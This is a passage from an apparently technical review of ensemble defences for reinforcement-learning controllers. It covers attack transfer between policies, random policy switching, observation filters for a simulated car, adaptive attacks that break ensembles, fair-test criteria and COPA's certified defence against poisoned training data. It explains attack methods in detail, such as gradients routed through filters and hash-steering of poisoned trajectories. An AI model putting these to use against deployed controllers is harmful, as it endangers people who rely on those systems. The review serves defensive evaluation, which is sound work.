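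*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how many points policies lose under attack in Breakout, another Atari game, for Huang and colleagues' three algorithms and for PPO, a popular successor to TRPO. The table shows the average score with no attack, under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and under the paper's stronger attack.

| Target | No attack | FGSM, full access | FGSM, substitute | Stronger attack, full access | Stronger attack, substitute |
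|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 | 7 | 28 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 | 8 | 20 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 | 6 | 22 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 | 7 | 20 |

FGSM removed 90–92% of the score with full access and 67–69% through a substitute. The stronger attack builds each change from the recent sequence of frames, actions and earlier changes, guided by an estimate of how much future reward the target will lose as a result. It removed 92–95% of the score even through a substitute. A designer who tested an ensemble only with transferred FGSM attacks would therefore think it much safer than it is. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN policy trained to resist altered images scored 17.9 without an attack and 16.1 under FGSM, but −10.2 under the stronger attack.

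Transfer also depends on which policy the attacker starts from. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn to predict how a scene will change and train their policies on those predictions. The agents process images in the same way but learned their internal representations from different objectives. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, attacks computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other three agents with an average of about 235 points out of 1,000 over a range of attack strengths, while attacks computed on the original Dreamer left about 445. Comparing scores with 1,000 rather than with each agent's normal score slightly overstates the damage, and the results cover only one task. Still, designers who used only the original Dreamer as the source would have underestimated the danger to the other agents.

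Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked a small robot driving around an indoor track. They altered the encoded camera image and measured the share of steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. This share was 9% without an attack. An attack that pushed the robot's actions as far as possible from its normal ones raised it to 83.9% with full access to the target's gradients, but only to 34.7% with gradients from a substitute. An attack aimed at predicted safety violations raised it to 81.9% with full access and 65.2% with a substitute. This smaller gap could be due to chance, since there were only five full-access runs.

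The second attack needs only recordings of safe driving and a similar environment to practise in. In simulation, recordings of a different policy worked about as well as recordings of the target, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the resulting violation costs across 11 pairs of policies. Keeping the members' weights secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can get recordings of any competent policy for the task.

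The widest test of transfer between unlike designs comes from robot policies that learn mainly from demonstrations. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a printed pattern 25 centimetres wide against one such policy and placed it under an object the robot had to handle. In simulation, four other policies succeeded in 93–99% of episodes without a patch, 76–92% with a random pattern and 26–50% with the optimised one. One of the four did worse than the policy the researchers had optimised the pattern against. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) also found strong transfer between imitation-learning algorithms, with worst-case losses of 88%, 99% and 100% of task success on three tasks.

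Separately trained Atari policies fail on the same images, and this looks like a common-cause failure that comes from the task and the way networks learn it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) found directions of unusual sensitivity in Atari policies regardless of the training algorithm or network variant. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), changes chosen without reference to any particular policy did about as much harm as tailored ones.

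### What transfer does to a vote

These experiments measured policies one at a time, so the effect on a vote has to be worked out. Suppose an attacker builds a change against one of three members and fools that member 90% of the time. Suppose also that the change fools each of the other two with probability t, independently. The vote fails when it fools at least two of the three, which has probability

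0.9(1 − (1 − t)²) + 0.1t²

If t is 10%, the vote fails 17% of the time, far less often than a single policy. If t is 50%, the vote fails 70% of the time. If t is 80%, it fails 93% of the time, more often than the single policy, because most members are then likely to be wrong.

The Breakout losses can't be used as values of t, because one missed ball can end a long run of points. Like the earlier arithmetic for five members, the formula ignores the possibility that wrong votes are split between different actions. That can happen here because FGSM doesn't steer fooled members towards the same action. But the formula covers an attacker who uses only one member, so it is too optimistic about one who has copies of all three. He can add their losses and compute one change from the combined gradient.

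### Random switching as a game

To see how much a random switch helps, suppose there are two policies and the attacker has prepared one attack for each. Each attack beats its own target 90% of the time and the other policy 10% of the time. He knows that the system tosses a fair coin before each decision, but he must choose his attack before the coin lands. Whichever attack he picks, it succeeds with probability

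½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 50%

This is much lower than the 90% the attacker would achieve against one known policy. But if each attack also beats the other policy 80% of the time, he succeeds ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.8 = 85% of the time, so switching lowers his success rate by only five percentage points. Adding more policies helps little, because with N policies and a transfer rate of t, the attack succeeds with probability (0.9 + (N − 1)t)/N, which approaches t as N grows. With ten policies and 80% transfer, it still succeeds 81% of the time.

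An even choice is best here because the two policies are equally vulnerable. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, worked out what to do when they are not. They built their defence for image classifiers, with one randomly chosen network labelling each image. They treat the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender fixes the probability pₙ of using each network n. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching the system, and he picks the attack that works best against them, but he can't see the next draw. If every image comes from an attacker, the defender chooses the probabilities to minimise

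maxᵤ Σₙ pₙ eₙᵤ

where eₙᵤ is the share of images on which attack u fools network n. For handwritten digits, Sengupta and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a simple layered network and a recurrent network, and built an FGSM attack against each. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Network in use | Attack on convolutional | Attack on layered | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
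| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Layered | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

The best single network is the convolutional one, which the attacker fools 88.4% of the time. If the defender picks one of the three networks at random with equal probability, the attacker's best option is the attack designed for the layered network, which works about 76% of the time. The optimal mix uses the recurrent network for 66.5% of images, the convolutional one for 27.4% and the layered one for 6.1%. All three attacks then succeed about 71% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one. This is a real improvement over the convolutional network alone, but most altered images still fool the defender.

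The mix also depends on how common attacks are. When no users are attackers, the defender always uses the most accurate network, and starts to switch between networks only as altered images become more frequent. With six networks for photographs, all under attack, the optimal mix used only four of them and labelled 42% of images correctly, against about 22% for the best single network.

Choosing among networks with equal probability can be worse than always using the same one. After Sengupta and colleagues trained the three digit networks to resist FGSM, a stronger attack fooled them on 20%, 10% and 40% of images. Choosing evenly among them would fail about 23% of the time, whereas the convolutional network alone failed at most 20% of the time under every attack tested. By the same figures, using the convolutional network for 60% of images and the layered one for the rest would lower the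 failure rate to about 16%. Sengupta and colleagues tested the stronger attack on only 20 images, so these percentages are rough.

Switching depends on a property that Sengupta and colleagues call "differential immunity". They score an ensemble using the attack with the smallest relative gap between how often it fools the most vulnerable network and how often it fools the least vulnerable one. The score would be close to 1 if each attack worked on only one network. It was 0.29 for the digit networks, despite their different architectures, and 0.34 for the photograph networks.

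The game also includes only the attacks on the defender's list, each built against one network, so the optimal mix is guaranteed only against those attacks. An attacker who knows the probabilities can search for a single change that works well against the whole mix, and adaptive attacks of this sort have defeated ensemble defences.

### When one mistake is enough

MTDeep labels each image separately, so one random draw decides each result, but a policy makes many decisions in a row. Suppose an episode has five critical moments, a wrong action at any of them is fatal, and the system tosses a coin at each one to choose its policy. With 10% transfer, each attack succeeds half the time. If the successes are independent, the system survives all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and fails in about 97% of episodes. A single known policy would fail in over 99.9%, so halving the risk at each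 decision lowers the failure rate per episode very little. If the five situations are similar, the successes won't be independent and the failure rate will be somewhat lower.

An attacker can exploit this by altering only selected frames. In the Breakout tests, such an attack cut the DQN policy's score from 356 to 58 when the attacker had full access to the policy, and to 68 when the attacker worked through a substitute.

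Suppose the system tosses the coin only once, at the start of the episode. If the attacker has prepared for the chosen policy, he almost always succeeds. If he has prepared for the other policy, he succeeds with probability 10% at each critical moment, and the system fails in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of episodes. The average failure rate is about 70%. Switching at every step does worse here because the vulnerable policy will probably be in control during at least one critical moment.

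The advantage of switching once lasts only if the attacker must commit to one attack before the episode starts. A sticker on the road commits him, but software that alters the camera feed lets him change his attack at every frame. If he has copies of both policies, he can compare the car's actions with what each policy would have done and work out which is driving. Switching at every step avoids this, because earlier draws don't help him predict the next one. For this to work, the system must draw each policy after he has altered the observation, using a random source he can't predict.

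Which schedule is better also depends on how many errors it takes to fail the task. The table adds a task that the system fails only if it errs at all five moments.

| Task and attacker | New draw at each moment | One draw per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One error is fatal, attack fixed in advance | 97% | 70% |
| One error is fatal, attacker identifies the policy after the first moment | 97% | over 99.9% |
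| Five errors needed, attack fixed in advance | 3% | 30% |
| Five errors needed, attacker identifies the policy after the first moment | 3% | 33% |

Frequent switching works well in the task that tolerates errors because the attacker would have to guess right repeatedly. It is worse for a car, where one error can cause a crash, unless the attacker can adjust during the drive. With 80% transfer, the switching schedule makes almost no difference for the car, which would fail in more than 99.9% of episodes with either schedule.

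Switching between policies is even less useful when the agents have memory. Zhang and colleagues found that altering frames early or often did especially heavy damage to the Dreamer agents, which carry an internal estimate of the scene from one frame to the next. If every member of an ensemble has received the same altered frames, a newly chosen member may start with an estimate that is already wrong.

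## Highway driving: three input filters in front of one policy

A designer can also try to remove an attack from the observation before the policy receives it. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated car by filtering each observation in three ways and averaging the results. The ensemble in the title consists of these three filters, and a single policy drives the car.

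### Three ways to clean an observation

The car drives in Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. It observes 25 numbers that describe the positions and speeds of vehicles on the road, and it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Mohan and colleagues trained a deep Q-network for 6,000 episodes without attacks and then left it unchanged. In the tests, an attacker altered every observation with the fast gradient sign method, and each altered observation went through three filters in parallel.

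The first filter adds a random amount between −η and η to each number to disturb the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal observations and so should make an altered one more normal. Autoencoders usually have a narrow middle layer that forces them to discard detail, but this one has 64 units in the middle for an input of 25 numbers, so it could learn to copy its input, including any attack.

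The third filter uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which normal observations vary most, keeps those and drops the rest. If the speeds of two cars normally rise and fall together, for example, PCA may keep their common speed and drop the difference. The policy then acts on the average

ŝ = (s_noise + s_autoencoder + s_PCA) / 3

Mohan and colleagues ran 100 episodes per condition in two scenarios, ordinary highway driving and an easier one with merging traffic. The table shows the mean reward and the share of episodes with a collision.

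| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collisions | Merge reward | Merge collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 3% | 11.93 | 1% |
| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 50% | 2.90 | 69% |
| Attack, noise | 6.57 | 25% | 7.85 | 39% |
| Attack, autoencoder | 6.94 | 24% | 7.83 | 39% |
| Attack, PCA | 7.15 | 26% | 8.07 | 39% |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 | 9% | 11.49 | 2% |

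The averaged filters recovered about half of the lost reward on the highway and 95% in the merge scenario. With nine collisions in 100 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 16%, but the drop from 50% is too large to be due to chance.

The average outperforms every single filter by a surprising margin. This may be because each filter distorts the observation in its own way, and three unrelated distortions of equal size average out to 58% of the size of one. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the filters compensate for one another's failures, but they didn't test pairs of filters, so it is unclear which filters matter. They also didn't run the filters without an attack, which would have shown how much the filters worsen normal driving.

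The paper gives no value for η, for the number of directions that PCA keeps, or for the attack size ε. The missing ε is the most serious omission, because without it a reader can't tell whether the altered observations were still plausible. An Atari attacker can spread a change over thousands of inputs, but an attacker here has only 25 and probably needs to change each one much more.

### The policy is still alone

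The filters protect only against altered observations, so the deep Q-network remains a single point of failure. They can't help if the network chooses badly on a clean observation or was trained on a faulty reward. They also don't protect against an adversarial policy, because its actions produce genuine observations.

*ATHENA* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, comes closer to a real ensemble. It trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The driving equivalent would be three policies, each trained behind its own filter. An altered observation that got through one filter would sway only one of the three votes, whereas in the averaged design it shifts the only observation the policy receives. *ATHENA* reports that it is hard to find two or three transformations that work against every attacker, which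 is a reason to doubt that three filters are enough.

### Sending the attack through the filters

In the published algorithm, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss J from the bare policy π. He knows the network's weights but takes no account of the filters, so this is a fixed attack. An adaptive attacker would treat the filters and the policy as one function. If F(s) is the averaged output of the filters for an observation s, he looks for the change δ that maximises the average of

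J(π, F(s + δ))

over the random noise, with no entry of δ larger than ε.

None of the three filters makes this difficult. PCA is a fixed linear operation P, and the autoencoder is a small network with ordinary gradients. For the noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a standard technique that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe under the name Expectation over Transformation. Apart from clipping at the ends of the allowed range, the gradient he needs is

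⅓(I + A + P)ᵀ ∇J

where ∇J is the policy's gradient at the cleaned observation, A holds the autoencoder's derivatives, and I is the identity matrix, because adding noise lets any change pass straight through.

Suppose the observation has only two numbers, the speeds of two cars ahead, and the policy's preference for accelerating is 3 × the first speed − 1 × the second. The fixed attack raises the first speed by ε and lowers the second by ε, which adds 4ε to the preference. A PCA filter that keeps only the common speed removes this change. An attacker who knows about the filter raises both speeds by ε instead. The filter keeps this change, so the preference rises by 3ε − ε = 2ε. If the autoencoder behaves like PCA, averaging all three filters leaves an increase of 4ε/3 under the fixed attack and 2ε under the adaptive one.

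Any change along the directions that PCA keeps passes through two of the three filters intact, so at least two thirds of it reaches the policy unless the autoencoder's output shifts in the opposite direction.

The missing test is therefore an attack on F and π together, with the same ε, in both scenarios. Mohan and colleagues plan to try stronger attacks, but a stronger attack on the bare policy would still ignore the filters. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tests a joint attack on a policy with a detector and a denoising filter in front of it. At worst, the reward under the joint attack was 28% lower than under the fixed attack. In some tasks it was higher, which suggests that the joint search didn't always find a good attack.

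The closest precedent is feature squeezing, a defence in which one image classifier labels an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. The system rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. On handwritten digits, its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who didn't know about it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, included the filters in their search for adversarial images and fooled the classifier behind each filter on every photograph they tried. The colour filter raised the average distortion they needed from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still imperceptible, and the smoothing filter didn't raise it. Combining the filters gave little more protection than the colour filter alone.

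### From 48% to zero

Ensembles of complete image classifiers have also looked much stronger than they were. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues trained three networks together on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged their output probabilities. The networks were meant to agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. For a picture of a cat, one network might spread its remaining probability over dog, frog and deer, another over car, truck and ship, and the third over bird, horse and aeroplane. A change to the picture that pushes the first network towards "dog" should then have little effect on the others.

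To measure this, Pang and colleagues remove the right label from each network's output and scale what remains to length 1. With the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

det(MᵀM)

which is 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are identical. Training rewards a high value, along with a term that keeps some probability on the wrong labels.

Projected gradient descent repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. With ε = 0.01, the diverse ensemble correctly labelled 48.4% of the images altered this way, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained without the diversity term. The attack targeted the whole ensemble, but it took only ten steps of size ε/10. Each pixel could therefore move at most ε from its starting point, so a change that started near −ε could never reach +ε.

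Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same trained networks with the same limit on the change.

| Attack | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original attack, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The second attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong and works back towards the original. None of these steps uses knowledge of the diversity term. The ensemble had seemed robust mainly because the first attack stopped too early.

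Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other ensembles. In the first, each network learned to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image, and accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. The second took a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different precisions. A vote has no useful gradient, so they attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, and accuracy fell to 1.5%.

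### A vote that kept a small advantage

In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built an ensemble from stronger members. Three networks voted on every CIFAR-10 image. Each had gone through a different version of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and already resisted many attacks by itself.

Devvrit and colleagues also designed attacks for this combiner. One finds the least confident member that is still right, changes the image slightly to mislead it, and repeats until the majority is wrong. Another targets each pair of members in turn, because two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong. Under the strongest attack, the vote was right on 57.32% of images, and the best single member scored 54.86%. Three networks trained by the same method reached only 54.9%, so most of the gain came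 from mixing methods.

Averaging the same three mixed networks gave 51.9%, worse than the best member alone. The weakest network was confidently wrong on many altered images, which shifted the average toward its errors.

The choice of attack affected the results more than the ensemble did. A strong attack on the members' averaged outputs left the voting ensemble with 65.22%. If Devvrit and colleagues had stopped at that attack, they would have reported a gain of about ten percentage points instead of two and a half. The best of all 35 possible trios from seven networks reached 59.84%, while its strongest member scored 57.6% alone. Both gains are small, and the second slightly overstates the benefit because it comes from the best of 35 trios. Still, they are reasonable evidence that voting can add some robustness when the members are already robust.

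### RoAd-RL tests filters one at a time

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence over 115,200 episodes in a highway task and a moon-landing task. This benchmark doesn't fill the gap for driving policies. Every combination had one policy and at most one filter, so it covers neither ensembles of policies nor averaged filters. The attacks are again fixed, because the attack code receives the policy without the filter.

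Its results raise doubts about the earlier experiment. An undefended deep Q-network on the highway kept 96.9% of its normal score under the fast gradient sign method, averaged over values of ε up to 0.05. In the 2025 experiment, such a network kept only 19%. A larger ε in 2025 or differences in training could explain the gap.

The benchmark also shows why filters should be tested without an attack. Attacks barely affected one of the other highway agents, but averaging its last three observations cut its score to about 54% of normal. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with older ones cut it to about 16%.

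### What a fair test needs

Attacks can contain errors too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network and from noisy versions of the image. Their first attack brought the defence's accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, then showed that each round of the attack had measured the allowed change from the already altered image rather than from the original, so after 20 rounds the change could be 20 times too large. The corrected attack still cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

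A very large ε offers a quick check in the other direction. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so with ten equally common classes, no classifier can get more than about 10% right. The yes-or-no ensemble's reported accuracy at that ε was nearly 40%, which meant that its designers' attack wasn't working.

At a minimum, a fair adversarial test of an ensemble controller should meet these conditions:

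1. The testers state how far the attacker may change each part of the observation, and a separate program checks the saved observations against that limit. The attacker knows the members, the filters and the combiner.
2. He attacks the complete controller. That means following gradients through the filters, averaging over any random choices and trying at least one method built for the combiner, such as attacking the smallest group of members that can swing a vote.
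3. He keeps searching until more steps and fresh starts no longer lower the score. A second attack of a different kind, preferably one that doesn't use gradients, checks the result.
4. The report includes the controller's score without an attack and the score of its best single member under the strongest attack on that member. It also includes one policy trained with the same total budget, since several policies may owe their advantage to the extra training.
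5. The attacker tries to lower the reward of a whole episode or cause a collision, and he may save his changes for the critical moments. The testers repeat the experiment with several separately trained ensembles, because a single one may have been lucky.

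## Poisoned training records: policies trained on separate shares of the data

The attackers in the last two sections altered what a finished policy observed, whereas a poisoning attacker corrupts its training data. The best opportunities for poisoning are in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns entirely from existing recordings, as the pole-balancing policies did. Designers often assemble these recordings from crowdsourced or third-party sources, according to *CS-GBA* (2026), which presents a poisoning attack. A company that buys thousands of hours of driving data can't watch all of it, so it could easily miss a few recordings in which cars speed up behind trucks with a certain logo.

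An ensemble gives little protection against poisoned records if all its members learn from the same data. In Bootstrapped DQN, for example, ten members draw on one shared store, so a single poisoned record can reach all ten. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the records among the members, so that each record can influence only one vote.

This division makes it possible to give a certificate, a proof that an action or a reward bound holds for every attack up to a stated size. The experiments described so far tested defences only against particular attacks, so a better attack could overturn their results, as happened to the image classifiers whose accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

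### Dividing the recordings

A trajectory records the observation, action and reward at every step of one episode. COPA assigns each trajectory to a share with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any data into a whole number. For Atari games, Wu and colleagues add up all the pixel values in all of a trajectory's frames. With 50 shares, they divide the sum by 50 and use the remainder as the share number. For example, a trajectory whose pixel values add up to 1,234,567 goes into share 17.

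Under the hash rule, a trajectory's share depends only on its own content, so inserting a trajectory changes only one of the 50 shares. Assigning trajectories to the shares in turn would be simpler, but an attacker could then change all 50 by inserting one trajectory at the front, which would move every other trajectory to the next share.

Each member then trains on its own share. The proof assumes that training on the same data always produces the same policy, so the designers also have to fix the random seeds. Otherwise a member could change even if nobody had altered its share.

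COPA measures an attack by its poisoning size, the number of trajectories the attacker adds plus the number removed. Replacing a trajectory counts as two because the old one disappears from its share and the new one may land in a different share, so one replacement can corrupt two members. The attacker can choose which share the new trajectory lands in by adjusting a few pixels until the sum of the pixel values leaves the right remainder. The proof allows for this by assuming that the attacker always corrupts the members whose votes matter most.

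### How many votes an attacker can change

Suppose nₐ members vote for the winning action a, and n_b members vote for the runner-up b. A poisoning size of K changes at most K shares, so at most K members can behave differently. A corrupted member does the most damage by moving its vote from a to b, which cuts the margin by two. In the worst case, a falls to nₐ − K votes and b rises to n_b + K. The ensemble therefore keeps choosing a as long as K is no larger than

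⌊(nₐ − n_b − t) / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 0 if a wins ties and 1 if b does. This number is the tolerance of the vote. COPA breaks ties by a fixed order of the actions. If there are more than two actions, the designers compute the formula for every rival of a and take the smallest result.

Suppose 50 members vote 38 to 12 for braking over accelerating. If 12 corrupted members switch to accelerating, braking still wins 26 to 24. A thirteenth switch ties the vote, so the tolerance is 13 if braking wins ties and 12 if it doesn't. Each replaced trajectory counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only six replacements in either case. If the original 12 dissenters split evenly between accelerating and changing lanes, braking leads each rival by 32 votes, and the tolerance rises to 16 if braking wins ties and 15 if it doesn't.

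This proof relies only on the fact that a poisoned trajectory can't affect a member that never trains on it. The members may share any number of faults, because the proof doesn't assume that they fail independently. That assumption was the weak point of N-version programming.

Wu and colleagues prove that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about how the members learn. For any vote, they can construct a training algorithm for which poisoning one trajectory more than the tolerance can change the action. Their example algorithm looks up the most similar recorded situation and copies the action with the highest reward, so an attacker can control a member by inserting one trajectory with a very large reward. Practical algorithms are probably harder to control with one trajectory, in which case the true tolerance is higher than the certified one.

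Designers can use the result even if they suspect that their data are already poisoned, because it holds whichever of the two datasets is the clean one. If their data differ from the clean data by at most K trajectories, then wherever their ensemble's tolerance is at least K, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have chosen the same action. For example, suppose five poisoned trajectories have corrupted five members, and the car meets a truck with the attacker's logo. If the vote is 45 to 5 for braking, an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have braked.

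### Counting votes over several steps

An attacker doesn't need to change every action. In Pong, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the point, and a close vote at that moment is easier to flip. Wu and colleagues call such moments bottleneck states. To protect them, COPA offers two combiners that also count votes from recent steps. One adds up the votes over a fixed window of the last W steps. The other chooses a new window at each step by trying every length up to a maximum and picking the one with the largest average margin per step.

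In an example from Wu and colleagues, six members choose between actions A and B. At the current step they split three to three, and the tie rule picks A. One corrupted member could change this result, so the single-step vote has a tolerance of zero. Over the last seven steps, A leads by 36 votes to 6. A corrupted member can move at most one vote per step from A to B, which cuts A's lead of 30 by up to 14. Two corrupted members would still leave A two votes ahead, but a third could put B in front, so the vote over this fixed window has a tolerance of two.

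The changing window has a tolerance of only one here. Without an attack it uses all eight recorded steps. But if an attacker makes two members vote for B throughout, the latest step has the widest average margin, at five to one for B. The combiner then shortens its window to that step and picks B, so the attack has changed the window as well as the votes.

A window helps only where the right action stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and all six members switch from driving on to braking at the same moment. With a fixed window of four steps, the first vote is 18 to 6 for driving on and the second is tied at 12 to 12, so braking may not win until the third. At ten decisions a second, the car reacts up to 0.2 seconds late, and at 50 kilometres per hour it travels nearly three metres in that time.

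The action certificate for driving on would still be valid during the delay. It guarantees only that poisoning doesn't change the action, which could still be a bad one.

A changing window would brake immediately in this case, because the latest step has a unanimous margin of six and every longer window has a smaller average. But if only four of the six members voted to brake, a longer window would have the larger average margin and the car would drive on.

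### From single actions to total reward

An action certificate applies to one observation. If poisoning changes a single action, the car ends up in situations that the clean ensemble never encountered, and the certificates along the original route no longer help. COPA's second certificate is a lower bound on the total reward, so it has to account for those new situations.

It does this with a tree search that starts at a poisoning size of zero, where only one drive is possible and its reward is known. At each step of that drive, the search calculates how large an attack would have to be before another action could win the vote. It then raises K to the smallest of these sizes, takes the new action in the simulator and follows the drive to its end, counting the new votes at each step. Whenever an attack of size K could make several actions win, the drive splits into branches. The lowest total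 reward among the branches is the bound for that K, and the search moves on to the next larger size.

Suppose the clean drive earns 30 points and its closest vote has a tolerance of 3. The bound is then 30 for attacks up to size 3. An attack of size 4 could change the action at that step. If the new branch earns 22 points and the attack can't change any other vote, the bound for size 4 is 22.

The search requires an exact test of which actions an attacker could make win. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, ties go to the earlier action, and the attacker controls K = 5 members. The third action cannot win, even though moving five votes to it from the leader would put it ahead of the leader by six to five, because the second action would still have nine. To win with six votes, it would need the attacker to take five votes from the first action and four from the second, which is more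 than five members can provide. The search can therefore leave out this branch.

For a fixed window, finding the exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. COPA instead uses a larger set that includes every possible action, which keeps the bound valid but may make it lower than necessary. The bound is also pessimistic because the search lets the attacker corrupt a different group of K members at every step, whereas real poisoning fixes the group during training.

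The reward certificate also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the car always starts in the same state and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Real traffic is not deterministic. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating each action many times to find its likely results, which would give a bound that holds with high probability, but they leave this for later work.

The number of branches is also an obstacle. Two possible actions at each of 30 steps give over a billion possible drives. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. They didn't have to shorten Highway, where a full episode lasts only 30 steps.

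### Results in two games and a driving simulator

Freeway and Breakout are Atari games. In Freeway the player crosses a busy road, so the right action is usually to go forward. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle and often has to change direction. Highway is the traffic simulator from the previous section. Wu and colleagues trained the members with DQN and two related algorithms, QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average.

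The table shows the results for DQN with 50 shares. The rewards are averages over 20 episodes without poisoning, and the tolerance is the average over all steps.

| Controller | Freeway reward | Freeway tolerance | Breakout reward | Breakout tolerance | Highway reward | Highway tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, all data | 12.00 | none | 97.60 | none | 28.90 | none |
| 50 members, one-step vote | 10.95 | 16.8 | 60.25 | 2.1 | 29.05 | 7.2 |
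| 50 members, fixed window of 4 | 11.65 | 17.2 | 14.95 | 1.9 | 13.43 | 6.3 |
| 50 members, changing window up to 5 | 11.90 | 16.9 | 45.00 | 1.6 | 22.51 | 6.3 |

The highest possible tolerance is 25, when all 50 members vote the same way. An average of 17 in Freeway means the members mostly agreed, while an average of 2 in Breakout means a typical action led by only four or five votes. Increasing the shares from 30 to 50 raised the one-step tolerance in Freeway from 9.9 to 16.8, but the vote did not become more one-sided, because both figures are about two thirds of the maximum for their number of members.

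Windows helped only in Freeway, and only slightly. In Highway, the one-step vote changed the car's action at 56% of steps. The fixed window changed it at 26% and earned less than half as much reward. This is the pedestrian problem on a larger scale, because the car needs to react quickly and the old votes delay it.

Dividing the data did not reduce the reward in Highway, but reduced it by about 9% in Freeway, where most members learned more slowly than the single policy and a few failed to learn. In Breakout the reward fell from 98 to 60, but the single policy's scores had a standard deviation of 117, so chance could explain much of that gap with 20 episodes.

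Training policies on separate shares of the data doesn't save computation. In the Atari games, each member trained for as many steps as the single policy, so 50 members needed 50 times as many training steps. With the changing window, an episode of Freeway took 79 seconds instead of 2.5, and an episode of Breakout took 108 seconds instead of 2.

Wu and colleagues conclude that QR-DQN and C51 give more robust ensembles than DQN, but the average tolerances only weakly support this. With one-step votes and 50 shares, all three algorithms averaged 16.8 in Freeway. In Highway, C51 averaged 8.0, DQN 7.2 and QR-DQN 6.5, and the results varied by more than one point between runs.

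The reward bounds give better evidence for the two algorithms, which nearly always beat DQN on this measure. Windows again improved the bounds only in Freeway, and 50 shares gave higher bounds than 30. But the guaranteed rewards in the two Atari games are small because the searched episodes are short. Even without poisoning, the one-step DQN ensemble earned only 4 points in 400 steps of Freeway and 2 points in 75 steps of Breakout. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that COPA can guarantee at least half of its Freeway reward if no more than 0.008% of the trajectories are poisoned.

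### Twenty-five trajectories out of 121,892

Wu and colleagues' Freeway data contained 121,892 trajectories, so even a unanimous vote of 50 members tolerates changes to only about 0.02% of them. A malicious supplier who provided 1% of the data could poison about 1,219 trajectories. The tolerance depends on the number of members and doesn't grow with the amount of data. To tolerate that many changes, COPA would need at least 2,438 members voting unanimously, each trained on only about 50 trajectories. More shares raise the highest possible tolerance, but they also make each member weaker and more likely to disagree with the others.

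Small shares cause particular trouble in rare situations. If only 30 trajectories show an overturned truck in snow, at least 20 of the 50 members train on none of them, whereas a single policy trained on all the data would train on all 30. A defence against poisoning can therefore make a car less safe in situations where no attacker has altered the data.

The certificates also don't cover attacks on the finished system. Members trained on separate shares still learn the same task with the same algorithm and network design, and observation attacks transferred best between Atari policies under those conditions. An attacker who corrupts the training program can reach all the members, and malicious contributors to joint training are a different problem.

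### Noise instead of separate shares

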